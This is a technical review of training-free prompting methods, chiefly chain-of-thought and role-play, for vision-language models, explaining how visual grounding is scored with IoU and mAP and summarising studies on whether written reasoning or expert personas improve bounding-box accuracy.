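# Training-free prompting for language and vision-language models, and how the methods compare on visual grounding

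## What a prompt can change, and how locating things in images is scored

Prompting changes what an AI model does by changing the instruction, the image or the way of asking. Researchers call such methods training-free because they leave the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. The main methods ask the model to write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought), tell it to answer as an expert (role-play), have it describe what it sees, set strict rules for the answer, put marks on the image, or use a program to search for better wording. Several began with text-only language models, and people now also use them on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text.

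Whether a method helps depends a good deal on the kind of answer wanted, and a location is a demanding kind. Visual grounding is the task of finding the region of an image that a text describes. A VLM usually answers with coordinates, which a program can compare with a box that a person drew. ("Grounding" also means tying an answer to source documents, a sense that plays no part here.)

### How a VLM writes a location

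Most current VLMs have three parts: a visual encoder, a connector and a language model (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025, *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*). The encoder cuts the image into small squares, for instance 14 or 16 pixels a side, and turns each into a list of numbers. The connector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the connector also merges the lists from each two-by-two block of neighbouring squares into one (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The language model then receives the image as a sequence of tokens, the units it reads and writes, alongside the tokens of the prompt.

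The language model then produces its answer one token at a time. Many VLMs have no separate component for locations and write a coordinate as they would write any other number. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Hi-Token*, note that the tokenizer of their base model, Qwen2.5-VL, splits a three-digit coordinate into three tokens, one per digit. A box with four such coordinates therefore takes twelve digit tokens, plus brackets and commas. If I is the image, T the prompt and y₁ to yₙ the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

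P(y | I, T) = P(y₁ | I, T) × P(y₂ | I, T, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | I, T, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The prompt T appears in every factor, so rewording it shifts the probability of each digit, even if the rewording doesn't change what the prompt asks for. The shift is usually too small to matter. But if it changes a leading 1 to a 2, the edge of the box moves by 100 units, and the model conditions all later digits on the wrong one.

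The number of wrong digits is also a poor measure of how far off a coordinate is. If the correct value is 200, an answer of 199 gets every digit wrong but misses by one pixel, while 300 gets one digit wrong and misses by a hundred. Other models give every coordinate value its own token. *GroundAnything* (2026) uses a thousand of them, for positions 0 to 999 across the image. The model's choice among these tokens still depends on the prompt.

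Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Decision Learning*, found that the boxes Qwen2.5-VL drew on brain scans shifted substantially between instructions with the same meaning. Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, measured a related effect in a different kind of system. A detector proposed boxes around people, seven per photograph on average, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, picked the best match. "A person" and "a human" led to different boxes on 17% of 263 photographs. This system does not write coordinates as text, so the figure applies to VLMs only by analogy, although a VLM that always writes its most probable digit similarly keeps only the top-scoring option.

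Other evidence suggests that paraphrase alone does no great damage to a recent VLM on ordinary photographs. The Spirit AI Agent Team (2026), in *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension*, gave the VLM Qwen3.5-9B each request in its original wording, as a paraphrase, and with irrelevant context added. Its average F1, a score that penalises both missed and surplus boxes, was 71.1, 72.0 and 70.9 respectively on one set of photographs. Grounding DINO, a specialised detector, fell from 73.0 to 63.5 with the added context. These averages could hide boxes that moved in opposite directions, and a box can move without changing whether it is scored as correct. The prompting methods also go further than paraphrase, because they change what the model writes before the box or what it has to take into account.

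Adding relevant material to a prompt does not always help. In *DetPO*, Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026) asked models to find unusual kinds of objects and added example images to the written instructions. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 11.4 to 7.0 out of 100, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 23.0 to 23.9. The researchers suspect that developers train these models on rigid request templates, which leaves them poorly prepared for anything else in the prompt.

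Besides writing a text prompt, a developer can adapt a model by fine-tuning it or by training a "soft" prompt. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, or a small added set of them, to reduce its errors on labelled examples. A fine-tuned model can also be fragile. The version of Qwen3.5-9B that the Spirit AI Agent Team fine-tuned scored 79.2 on the original wording but only 68.2 with added context. A soft prompt leaves the weights fixed. It is a series of vectors, found by training, that go into the model where word tokens would go. Gare and colleagues point out that training one requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model through an online interface typically do not give. A text prompt needs no such access, and a person can read it.

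### A plain request

Suppose a researcher wants boxes around anything abnormal in a brain scan. A plain request could be:

> Mark every area of this scan that looks abnormal. Answer in JSON, with one entry per area: {"box": [x1, y1, x2, y2], "label": "what it is"}. If there is no such area, answer only: none.

JSON is a text format that programs can read reliably. An answer in JSON might be [{"box": [120, 110, 220, 210], "label": "lesion"}]. A request for such an answer, with no persona, worked reasoning or extra rules, is a baseline prompt, against which more elaborate versions are compared. Li and colleagues used the same kind of baseline.

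The model may pick the wrong area, draw the box loosely around the right one, or return invalid JSON. It may also report a lesion in a healthy scan, and the agreed answer "none" doesn't reliably prevent this. In the Spirit AI Agent Team's tests on photographs, Qwen3.5-9B scored 90.4 when one object matched the request and 27.2 when none did.

### From overlap to a score

A bounding box is a rectangle around an object, given as four numbers. In the example, the first two numbers are the top-left corner and the last two are the bottom-right corner, in pixels measured from the top left of the image. Other conventions exist, and confusing them ruins the score.

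The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box is [100, 100, 200, 200] and the model outputs [120, 110, 220, 210]. The shared part runs from 120 to 200 across and from 110 to 200 down, an area of 80 × 90 = 7,200 square pixels. Each box covers 10,000, so together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 7,200 = 12,800, and the IoU is 7,200 / 12,800 = 0.56.

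That answer counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. For a square 100 pixels on a side, a predicted box of the same size can be shifted sideways by at most 33 pixels to pass at 0.5, 14 at 0.75, and 2 at 0.95. Smaller objects allow smaller shifts, so for a square 20 pixels on a side, a shift of 7 pixels fails even at 0.5.

Accuracy at a threshold is the share of requests for which the predicted box's IoU reaches that threshold. It can fall steeply as the threshold rises. On RefCOCO, an older set of photographs with descriptions, Zhu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at 67.7% with a threshold of 0.5 and 6.1% with a threshold of 0.95. The stronger GLM-4.1V-9B fell from 91.6% to 28.9%. Both models locate the object roughly far more often than they fit the box closely to it, and a change of prompt could affect either ability.

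Scores from different papers are risky to compare. *RefBench-PRO* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 86.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B across RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, while the scores Zhu and colleagues report for the same model and datasets at a threshold of 0.5 average 62.0. Different prompts, test splits or handling of coordinates might explain the gap, but neither team discusses it. Researchers should therefore compare a prompting method with a baseline they ran themselves in the same way.

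When an image may contain several objects or none, accuracy per request is too crude, so evaluators use average precision. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents, defines this as the area under the precision–recall curve. To plot this curve, evaluators sort the predicted boxes by the model's confidence and go down the list, calculating precision and recall at each step. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over object classes. In mAP@50, a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.50, while mAP@25 and mAP@75 use thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. Papers report the result either as a fraction or out of 100.

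Changing the ranking of the boxes can change average precision even when their coordinates stay the same. For example, a model might return three boxes for an image with two lesions, two of them correct. If the wrong box is ranked second, precision is 1 when the first lesion is found and 2/3 when the second is found, so average precision is 0.83. If the wrong box is ranked first, the values are 1/2 and 2/3, and average precision falls to 0.58. (Some evaluators smooth the curve first and get slightly different numbers.)

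VLMs do not attach a confidence to each box by default, which makes mAP awkward to use. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) therefore counts types of error instead. Gare and colleagues asked the model for a confidence per box and found that detection scores improved. So part of a gain in mAP may come from better ranking of the boxes rather than more accurate boxes.

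### Four kinds of task

In referring-expression tasks, the text singles out an object, such as "the cup behind the laptop". RefCOCO was long the standard test, but several recent models score around 90% on it. Gao and colleagues built RefBench-PRO as a harder successor, with 6,000 descriptions, many involving small objects or several steps of inference. A thousand of them describe something that is not in the image. For the rest, the score is accuracy averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. The best model in their December 2025 comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached 71.4%.

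Object detection means finding every instance of a category in an image. Roboflow20-VL, the benchmark that Gare and colleagues used, combines 20 datasets from fields that are rare in models' training data, such as aerial imagery and X-rays. Given only class names, Gemini 3 Pro reached an mAP of 21.9, which is low for such a strong model and leaves plenty of room for a prompt to help.

For screen elements, the request is an instruction such as "save the file" and the answer is normally a point to click, so IoU is not used. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 requests about professional software, a point is correct if it falls inside the target region, and an invalid answer counts as an error (*GroundCascade*, 2026). The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 76.6%, or 81.5% when the model may zoom in. General-purpose models have also become good at this. On a newer test,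 *PointerBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 83.2% of tasks.

The running example belongs to the fourth kind, abnormalities in medical scans. NOVA contains 906 brain MRI cases covering 281 rare conditions. With their baseline prompt, Li and colleagues measured an mAP@25 of 0.411, an mAP@50 of 0.245 and an mAP@75 of 0.065 for the largest Qwen2.5-VL model. *GAZE* (2026), a system that lets a model zoom and adjust contrast as a radiologist would, reached 58.2 out of 100 at an IoU of 0.3. These results are not directly comparable because the thresholds and models differ.

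### Why coordinates are not multiple choice

Many tests of spatial ability use questions with a few fixed answers, such as whether a cup is to the left or right of a plate. With four options, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and a rough idea of the scene is often enough to rule out the wrong ones. Visual grounding instead asks for a box around the target. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 positions allows about 250 billion boxes, and only a tiny share of them would be scored as correct for a small target. Written reasoning may well let a model pick the right option out of four, but it is less obvious how it would help the model decide whether an edge lies at pixel 112 or pixel 130.

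Gao and colleagues compared the two forms of question on their descriptions of absent objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly declined in 3.1% of cases when asked for a box, but was right in 55.1% when asked whether the object was there, yes or no. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 15.8% and 64.2%. Gao and colleagues interpret the yes-or-no results as close to chance. If so, much of the difference comes from the form of the question, and success on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that a prompt will improve the boxes a model produces.

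A model can also fail to write coordinates when it could easily choose a box from a list. In one experiment, *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gave a VLM a numbered list of candidate boxes with their coordinates. When the prompt asked for the right box's coordinates instead of its number, the VLM mostly returned nothing meaningful, although it only had to copy four numbers. Models trained for grounding are more dependable, but they can also produce malformed or truncated output, which the Spirit AI Agent Team scored as zero. Under such a rule, a prompt that makes the model write at length can lower the score even if the model locates objects just as well, because it may reach its output limit before it writes the box.

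## Chain-of-thought: reasoning in words before giving a location

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out its reasoning before its answer. The instruction can be as short as "think step by step". It adds no information about the image or the target, but it lets the model use its own written reasoning, as well as the image and the prompt, when it generates coordinates.

### How reasoning changes the answer

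Call the reasoning r and the final answer a. The model first samples r, then samples a with r as part of its input. Different passages can lead to the same answer, so the probability of an answer is a sum over every passage the model might write:

p(a | I, T) = Σᵣ p(r | I, T) × p(a | I, T, r).

The first factor is the probability that the model writes a particular passage, and the second is the probability of the answer given that passage. Reasoning helps if what the model writes is usually true and makes the right answer more likely than it was from the question alone.

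If the instruction is to click the button above the "Email" field, a model that doesn't reason in words has to find the field, work out what is above it and pick the button before it writes the first digit of a coordinate. With reasoning, it can first write that the button above the field is labeled "Continue". It then only has to find a button with a known label, which current models do well. But if it wrongly writes that the label is "Cancel", it will probably find that button just as easily and click in the wrong place.

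Whether reasoning helps can depend on how often the model writes the true spatial relation. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has to say which of two objects is nearer, and is right 85% of the time when it answers directly. When it reasons first, it writes the true relation 75% of the time, and its answer agrees with what it wrote 95% of the time, whether that relation is true or false. It is then right in 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5% of cases, 12.5 points lower than when it answers directly. If it wrote the true relation 95% of the time, it would be right in 90.5% of cases, 5.5 points higher than when it answers directly.

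A longer chain of thought has more steps that can go wrong. *Start Small, Think Big* (Yan, Chen and Zou, 2026) models a chain of C steps as succeeding only if every step does, so its probability of success is p₁ × p₂ × … × p_C, where pᵢ is the probability that step i succeeds. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a five-step chain succeeds 77% of the time and a ten-step chain 60%. The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that no later step corrects an earlier one. Models sometimes correct themselves, so the formula probably underestimates how often chains succeed.

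### From a prompt to a trained habit

In 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced the method to help language models with arithmetic word problems, by putting a few worked examples with the steps written out into the prompt. Every new kind of task needed new examples. Kojima and colleagues then found that adding "Let's think step by step" alone improved results on many benchmarks, though often by less than examples written for the task, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Self-consistency, another early addition, samples several chains and takes a vote on their answers. In the formula above, this estimates the sum over r from a handful of samples. Voting works well when answers can match exactly, but two boxes rarely have the same four numbers, so a vote over boxes needs another rule, such as keeping the box that overlaps most with the rest.

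Developers have since trained models to reason in words without being prompted to. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train its o1 models to write a long chain of thought before answering (*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models). The strongest open models now reason by default. OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting that runs from "none" to "max", and the company bills reasoning tokens as output.

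Models trained to reason already think step by step, and prompting them to do so seems to help little on text tasks and sometimes to hurt. *Bounding Boxes to Improve Small Language Model Performance on Vision-Based Grading Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which the prompt had a smaller or even a negative effect on these models. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites a result from cognitive psychology tasks, in which the prompt significantly and consistently lowered the performance of reasoning models. Models without such training lost less. Both papers are summarizing other work, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

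*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* nevertheless recommends telling reasoning models to "think hard". In its example, ChatGPT-5 miscounted the references in a document after thinking for less than five seconds, then counted them correctly in a new conversation after about 400 seconds. This is a single anecdote about reasoning time, which developers can often set directly.

This history makes the evidence on images harder to interpret. Some researchers test the prompt by giving one model two different prompts. Others compare two models, only one of which was trained to reason. The second comparison mixes the effect of reasoning with everything else that changed in training, and provides little evidence about the effect of adding a sentence to a prompt.

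### Spatial questions with fixed answers

The broadest test, in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), ran 17 models on 13 benchmarks of multiple-choice questions about positions, depth, viewpoint and movement. One system prompt told the model to solve the question, and the other also told it to write out its thinking first. The added instruction lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average. A separate language model read the answers, so untidy formatting alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

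Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score fell from 62.7% to 59.7%. Its score dropped from 83.8% to 76.1% on the 3D part of the CV-Bench benchmark, but rose from 55.4% to 57.1% on another benchmark, 3DSRBench.

Chain-of-thought prompting made little difference to the scores of OpenAI's models, from a gain of 0.5 points for GPT-4o to a loss of 1.2 for GPT-5-nano. The GPT-5 models may well have reasoned internally under both prompts, which would make their small differences hard to interpret. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so its 0.5-point gain is a cleaner measure of the prompt's effect.

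Kancheti and colleagues also tested eight reasoning models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Six of them did better when the prompt did not ask for reasoning, by up to 1.8 points. Seven of the eight scored below the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B without reasoning, though this result is about training rather than prompting.

Averages like these hide many gains and losses. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for a step-by-step prompt on 440 spatial questions, counting a question as correct only if the model was right under both orderings. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 75.2% with the prompt. It corrected 65% of its earlier failures but got 18% of its earlier successes wrong. Gemma-3-4b's accuracy fell from 52.7% to 46.4%, because it corrected only 36% of its failures and got 44% of its successes wrong. Both models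 are small and dated, but only the prompt changed in each comparison.

Removing the reasoning gives equally mixed results. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They inserted a short, empty "thinking" passage so that each model would answer directly. Most scores changed by less than 2.5 points in either direction. The two large changes were gains of 6.2 and 5.2 points, both on questions that need several spatial steps, where written reasoning should have helped most.

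*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) looked more closely at why answers change. Zhang tested 15 open models and six closed ones on two-option questions, such as which of two objects is nearer. He took an open model's direct answer to be whichever option letter was more probable right after the question. To get a reasoned answer, he first let the model write up to 512 tokens after "Let's think step by step". On a pool of 2,850 questions, reasoning significantly lowered accuracy in six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised it in one.

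Part of that loss comes from one set of drawings in which the nearer shape is always the larger. A model can do well on them by relying on size, and writing out reasoning first tends to disrupt this. Without those drawings, three models lose significantly and one gains. On 767 questions about photographs, which Zhang had held back, seven models changed by between −3.1 and +1.3 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. In these near-zero totals, losses on some tasks, such as judging relative depth, offset gains on others, such as judging which object is higher.

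Reasoning also helped some models a good deal. Many of them relied on the shortcut that whatever is lower in the picture is nearer. On drawings where this fails half the time, InternVL3.5-38B gained 11.6 points from reasoning, because writing out its steps made it rely less on the shortcut. Without reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B judged 96.3% of those drawings correctly, using which shape covers the other as the cue, and reasoning lowered its accuracy by 6.0 points.

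The invented calculation above describes this pattern fairly well. On depth questions about photographs, Zhang compared how often the relation a model wrote was correct with how often its direct answers were correct. The difference predicted the effect of reasoning to within 1.3 points on average, across 13 combinations of model and benchmark. A developer can make the same comparison to judge whether this prompt will help.

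### When the answer is a location

Clicking on a screen is closer to visual grounding than choosing a lettered option. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) took 390 steps from tasks on web pages and wrote two instructions for each. The direct instruction names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), while the relational one describes its position relative to another element ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). As on ScreenSpot-Pro, a click is correct if it lands in the target.

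The models tested were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two derived from it, UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1. All three scored much lower on relational instructions: averaged over runs with and without reasoning, scores fell from 91.0% to 35.0% for UI-TARS-1.5, from 86.9% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 92.8% to 65.8% for GTA1.

Reasoning narrowed UI-TARS-1.5's gap between direct and relational instructions from 63.3 points to 48.7. Part of the narrowing may come from worse results on direct instructions, where Wang and colleagues found that reasoning could mislead a model. On relational instructions, reasoning helped both UI-TARS-1.5 and the base model. GTA1 did worse with reasoning throughout. It scored 63.1% on relational instructions with reasoning, compared with about 68.5% without it, as inferred from the average.

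For two of the three models, reasoning helped when they had to work out which element to click, but tended to lower their scores when the instruction already named it. A click counts as correct anywhere inside a button, so these scores don't measure how accurately a model could draw a box.

The evidence most favourable to chain-of-thought for predicting boxes comes from RefBench-PRO. Gao and colleagues compared scores with and without "thinking" on two of its categories: descriptions that relate several objects, and descriptions that rely on common sense instead of naming the object. The table gives the benchmark's usual metric, accuracy averaged over IoU thresholds.

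| Model | What differs between the two scores | Relations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Two separately trained versions, "Instruct" and "Thinking" | 68.9 → 70.4 | 68.3 → 69.3 |
| Ovis2.5-9B | Thinking mode off and on | 58.7 → 62.3 | 61.0 → 61.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | A base model and a version trained to reason | 57.0 → 67.9 | 61.8 → 69.4 |

Thinking scored higher in all six comparisons, on a demanding measure. But the largest gains, for GLM-4.1V-9B, come from comparing a base model with one that had much more training of several kinds. The Ovis2.5-9B comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning, with gains of 3.6 points on relations and 0.7 on common sense. Even there, thinking was turned on or off in a model built to use it, which may not have the same effect as a "think step by step" prompt on an ordinary model. The comparisons also leave out descriptions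 by simple attributes or position, where, based on the results on screens, thinking would probably help less or even lower scores.

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without reasoning in the training examples. On the RefBench-PRO descriptions that have a target, the version trained with reasoning scored 64.1 and the version trained without it scored 62.1. On the older and easier RefCOCO family, the version trained with reasoning scored 87.0 and the other scored 87.1.

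Yan and colleagues found the opposite with models they trained by reinforcement learning. Training without written reasoning reached a mean IoU of 35.6 out of 100 with 40 examples, while training with it reached only 34.3 with 239. The best result without reasoning was 39.6. I would give these results less weight than the RefBench-PRO results because the scores are low and the training sets are very small. Neither set of results shows how an unchanged model responds to a new prompt.

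Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, tried to separate locating objects from working out how they relate. Their benchmark, RocketScience, pairs photographs and captions that differ only in how the objects are arranged, such as a chair to the left of a table and a table to the left of a chair. A pair counts only if the model answers all four questions about it correctly. A reasoning prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 0.19 to 0.51 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.20 to 0.44. Under this scoring rule, a moderate gain in accuracy per question produces a large gain in the score, which may partly explain why GPT-4o improved so much more here than in the tests by Kancheti and colleagues.

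For the localisation test, Hoehing and colleagues asked GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini for boxes around both objects, and checked whether the boxes were in the correct left-to-right order. With the left-hand object named first, GPT-4o was correct 96.1% of the time and o4-mini 96.7%. With the right-hand object named first, GPT-4o was correct 90.6% of the time and o4-mini 95.6%. They conclude that reasoning helps a model infer the relation but not locate the objects.

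That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The two models differ in training, a gap of five points in one of the two orders is not negligible, and a box could pass even if it was far too large or badly placed. But the result fits the one on screens, where reasoning helped with choosing the target.

Chain-of-thought would plausibly help less with the edges of a box. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* that language compresses continuous geometry into categories such as "left" or "behind". A phrase such as "at the upper left" can rule out other objects without fixing any edge. This is an argument from how language works, not an experimental finding.

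### Four explanations for the losses

**Invented visual detail.** Kancheti and colleagues replaced every image with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was then always correct. The same Qwen2.5-VL-7B model chose it 76.4% of the time when prompted to answer without reasoning and 43.4% when prompted to reason. Most of the models trained to reason chose it even less often, with GThinker lowest at 5.6%. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, one of these models, ViGoRL, described a cave entrance at the bottom of the grey image and gave coordinates for it.

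A blank image is an unusual input, so this result shows that reasoning can lead a model to invent things, but not how often it does so with a real picture. Zhang gives a better idea of the frequency, using drawings of overlapping shapes. He examined 3,014 cases in which one of seven models answered correctly when asked directly but incorrectly after reasoning. In 57% of them, the model wrote a false relation while reasoning. In another 24%, it wrote a true one but chose the wrong option, and in the rest it stated no relation.

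When models stated the relation correctly but still chose the wrong answer, the question had usually reversed the relation. After correctly writing that F was in front of K, models incorrectly answered 29.5% of questions of the form "Is K behind F?", but only 2.4% of those that repeated the relation as written.

Experiments that edit a model's reasoning show that false statements in it affect the answer. When Zhao and colleagues started the reasoning with a false claim, accuracy dropped substantially, and it partly recovered when they added "But I think" after the claim. Zhang replaced the first spatial claim with the true one and let the model continue. Five of six models then scored 14 to 35 points higher than when they answered directly. False statements are the best-supported of the four explanations.

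Early mistakes about what an image shows may matter more on medical images, where the signs are subtle. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning often did worse than direct answers on medical image questions. They suggest that reasoning compounds early uncertainty about what the image shows. Pointing the model to the relevant region, or giving it a good description, reduced this disadvantage and in several settings reversed it.

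**Competition between reasoning and localisation.** Writing text before giving a location does little harm in itself. To test whether writing any text makes a model use the image less, Zhang replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. After correction for a formatting effect, eight models stayed within 2.3 points of their accuracy when answering directly. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points.

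*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) provides similar evidence. It traces how spatial information that a model stores at the word for an object influences the answer. Two prompts that both make the model write before it answers had opposite effects. "Think step by step" suppressed this influence in eight of ten models, and asking the model to describe the object's location restored it in all eight.

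Models can also be trained to place points or boxes inside their reasoning, as in *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026). On spatial reasoning, that paper's 4-billion-parameter models matched and sometimes surpassed a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family.

The content of the text does compete with the image. Zhang mirrored 151 photographs, which reversed the correct answer to a question about left and right. On a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the image, seven models averaged 69.6 when answering directly. When he gave them the mirrored photograph with the reasoning they had written for the original, minus its conclusion, they averaged 3.4.

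In a similar test with drawings, the closed models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 instead followed the new image even when it contradicted their earlier text. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 kept to their text, but Zhang ran these three with reasoning switched off, so that setting, rather than the models, may explain the difference. But Claude Opus 5.5 generally failed to correct a false relation it had written, even after checking the image again.

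These experiments used questions with two options, which a model can answer directly from its own text, but it can't get a box that way unless the text contains coordinates. My best guess from the evidence is that the text largely determines which object gets the box, while the image still determines where the edges go, but none of these studies tested this.

Yan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between the length of the reasoning and the reward, which mostly measured how well the box fitted. They interpret length as a sign of difficulty, and a hard image could lead to both more text and a worse box even if the extra text did no harm. Kancheti and colleagues observed that GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters of reasoning and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking about 3,600, and they suggest that brevity protects the closed models. But the two models differ in many other ways, and GPT-5-mini may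 have done more reasoning than its visible text shows.

Zhang measured losses from reasoning of at most 512 tokens, so even short reasoning can do damage. Filler of equal length had little effect. Apart from the risk of reaching the output limit, longer reasoning probably matters mainly because it contains more claims that could be false.

GTA1, which was trained to output only coordinates, performed worse on every kind of instruction when it reasoned first. Wang and colleagues do not establish whether the training format or the reinforcement learning itself caused the decline. Their prompt could also be the cause, since GTA1 has no reasoning template and they adapted one from UI-TARS-1.5.

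The reverse mismatch, giving a model trained to reason a prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning, can be worse. When Kancheti and colleagues did this with GThinker, its accuracy fell by 23 points, and in one example it repeated a meaningless tag until it ran out of space. A prompt far from what a model saw in training can evidently break its output, whether or not the prompt asks for reasoning. This mismatch can't fully explain the results, though, because ViGoRL and TreeVGR, both trained for spatial reasoning, also scored higher without reasoning.

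### The brain scan with reasoning

The plain request for the brain scan needs only one new sentence and a small change at the end:

> Think step by step about which areas of this scan look abnormal. Then answer in JSON, with one entry per area: {"box": [x1, y1, x2, y2], "label": "what it is"}. If there is no such area, end with: none.

Suppose the scan is 512 pixels wide and its one lesion is at [100, 100, 200, 200]. The model might write:

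> The two halves of the brain should look alike, but one has a bright area that the other lacks. The bright area is in the patient's right hemisphere and reaches the midline.

Comparing the two halves could help the model find a faint lesion that it would otherwise miss. The last sentence can go wrong in two ways. Brain scans conventionally show the patient's right side on the left of the image, so "right hemisphere" is true for a lesion that appears on the left. But if the model draws its box on the right of the image, at [312, 100, 412, 200], the IoU is 0. The model makes the same kind of error when it writes a true relation and then answers wrongly.

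The claim about the midline is false. If the model gets the other three edges right but extends the right edge to the middle of the image, it outputs [100, 100, 256, 200]. The true box covers 10,000 square pixels and the predicted one 15,600, so the IoU is 0.64, which counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

If the model also describes a second bright area that isn't there, it will probably add a box for it. If that box ranks above the correct one, average precision for this scan falls from 1 to 0.5. Even if every sentence is true, the passage doesn't specify whether the left edge is at pixel 100 or pixel 120.

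A model's written reasoning can help a developer find the sentence that led to a bad bounding box, but it is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues found that models often gave a correct answer after reasoning that supported a different one. This mismatch was most common in the models that best withstood misleading text.

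## Role-play: asking the model to answer as an expert

Role-play prompting tells the model to answer as a given person, for example with "You are an experienced radiologist". Researchers often call this role a persona. The developer writes this extra text, which describes the persona rather than the image, whereas in chain-of-thought prompting the model writes the extra text that its answer depends on.

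### Why a role can change an answer

A language model is trained on text by many kinds of people, and its predictions depend on who seems to be writing. Radiologists use words such as "hyperintense" (unusually bright), hedge their conclusions and leave out what they consider normal. Asking the model to answer as a radiologist makes such text more probable, so it can change the model's vocabulary, tone, caution and choice of what to report. The role adds no knowledge, because the weights stay the same and a job title contains no information about the scan.

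*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known account of this. It describes a chat model as playing a character sketched in the prompt, and continuing the conversation as such a character plausibly would. The model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one in advance, and each reply narrows the range. The paper compares this to a game of twenty questions in which the model has supposedly thought of an object. If the player regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

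One can write this account as a sum, like the one over reasoning passages. If c is a character and a the answer,

p(a | I, T) = Σ_c p(c | I, T) × p(a | I, T, c).

A role instruction makes the model more likely to play characters that match the role. This helps only if those characters answer better than the ones the model would otherwise play, so a model already trained to be a knowledgeable assistant may gain little.

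Shanahan and colleagues also illustrate the limits of a role with a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Even when it plays a knowledgeable assistant, the model names France as champion, because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have said so. Similarly, a model that can't tell a faint lesion from healthy tissue still can't when it plays a radiologist.

Their paper offers a way of understanding models, not a method for making them more accurate. It concerns base models, which have not yet been trained further to act as assistants, and they say it is unclear how that training affects their account. Li and colleagues cite the paper as the basis for their role-play prompt, but it provides no evidence that such a prompt improves bounding boxes.

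### Accuracy, style and willingness to answer

A role can change whether an answer is right, how the model words it, and whether the model answers at all. People often confuse these three effects. If a radiologist role changes the label on a box from "bright spot" to "hyperintense focus" but not the coordinates, the answer sounds more expert but the IoU is the same.

A role can change a model's score by changing how often it refuses to answer, which is hard to spot from the score alone. Suppose a model finds the lesion in 60% of the scans it answers, but declines to interpret 20% of scans because they are medical. Its overall score is 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%. If a role cuts refusals to 5%, the score rises to 57%, although the model is no better at finding lesions. A role that made the model more cautious would lower the score.

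### Questions with known answers

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran the main early test of how roles affect accuracy, in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They gave open models from four families 2,410 multiple-choice questions, either without a role or with one of 162 roles, such as "lawyer" or "mother". None of the roles significantly improved accuracy, and some reduced it. For two of the models, both versions of Qwen2.5, none of the roles made a significant difference. Matching the role to the subject, such as using a lawyer for legal questions, raised accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points compared with a mismatched role.

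At least one role usually led to the right answer, so accuracy was much higher when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. But with 162 attempts at each question, random variation alone would produce a gain like this. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, most of their methods did little better than picking one at random.

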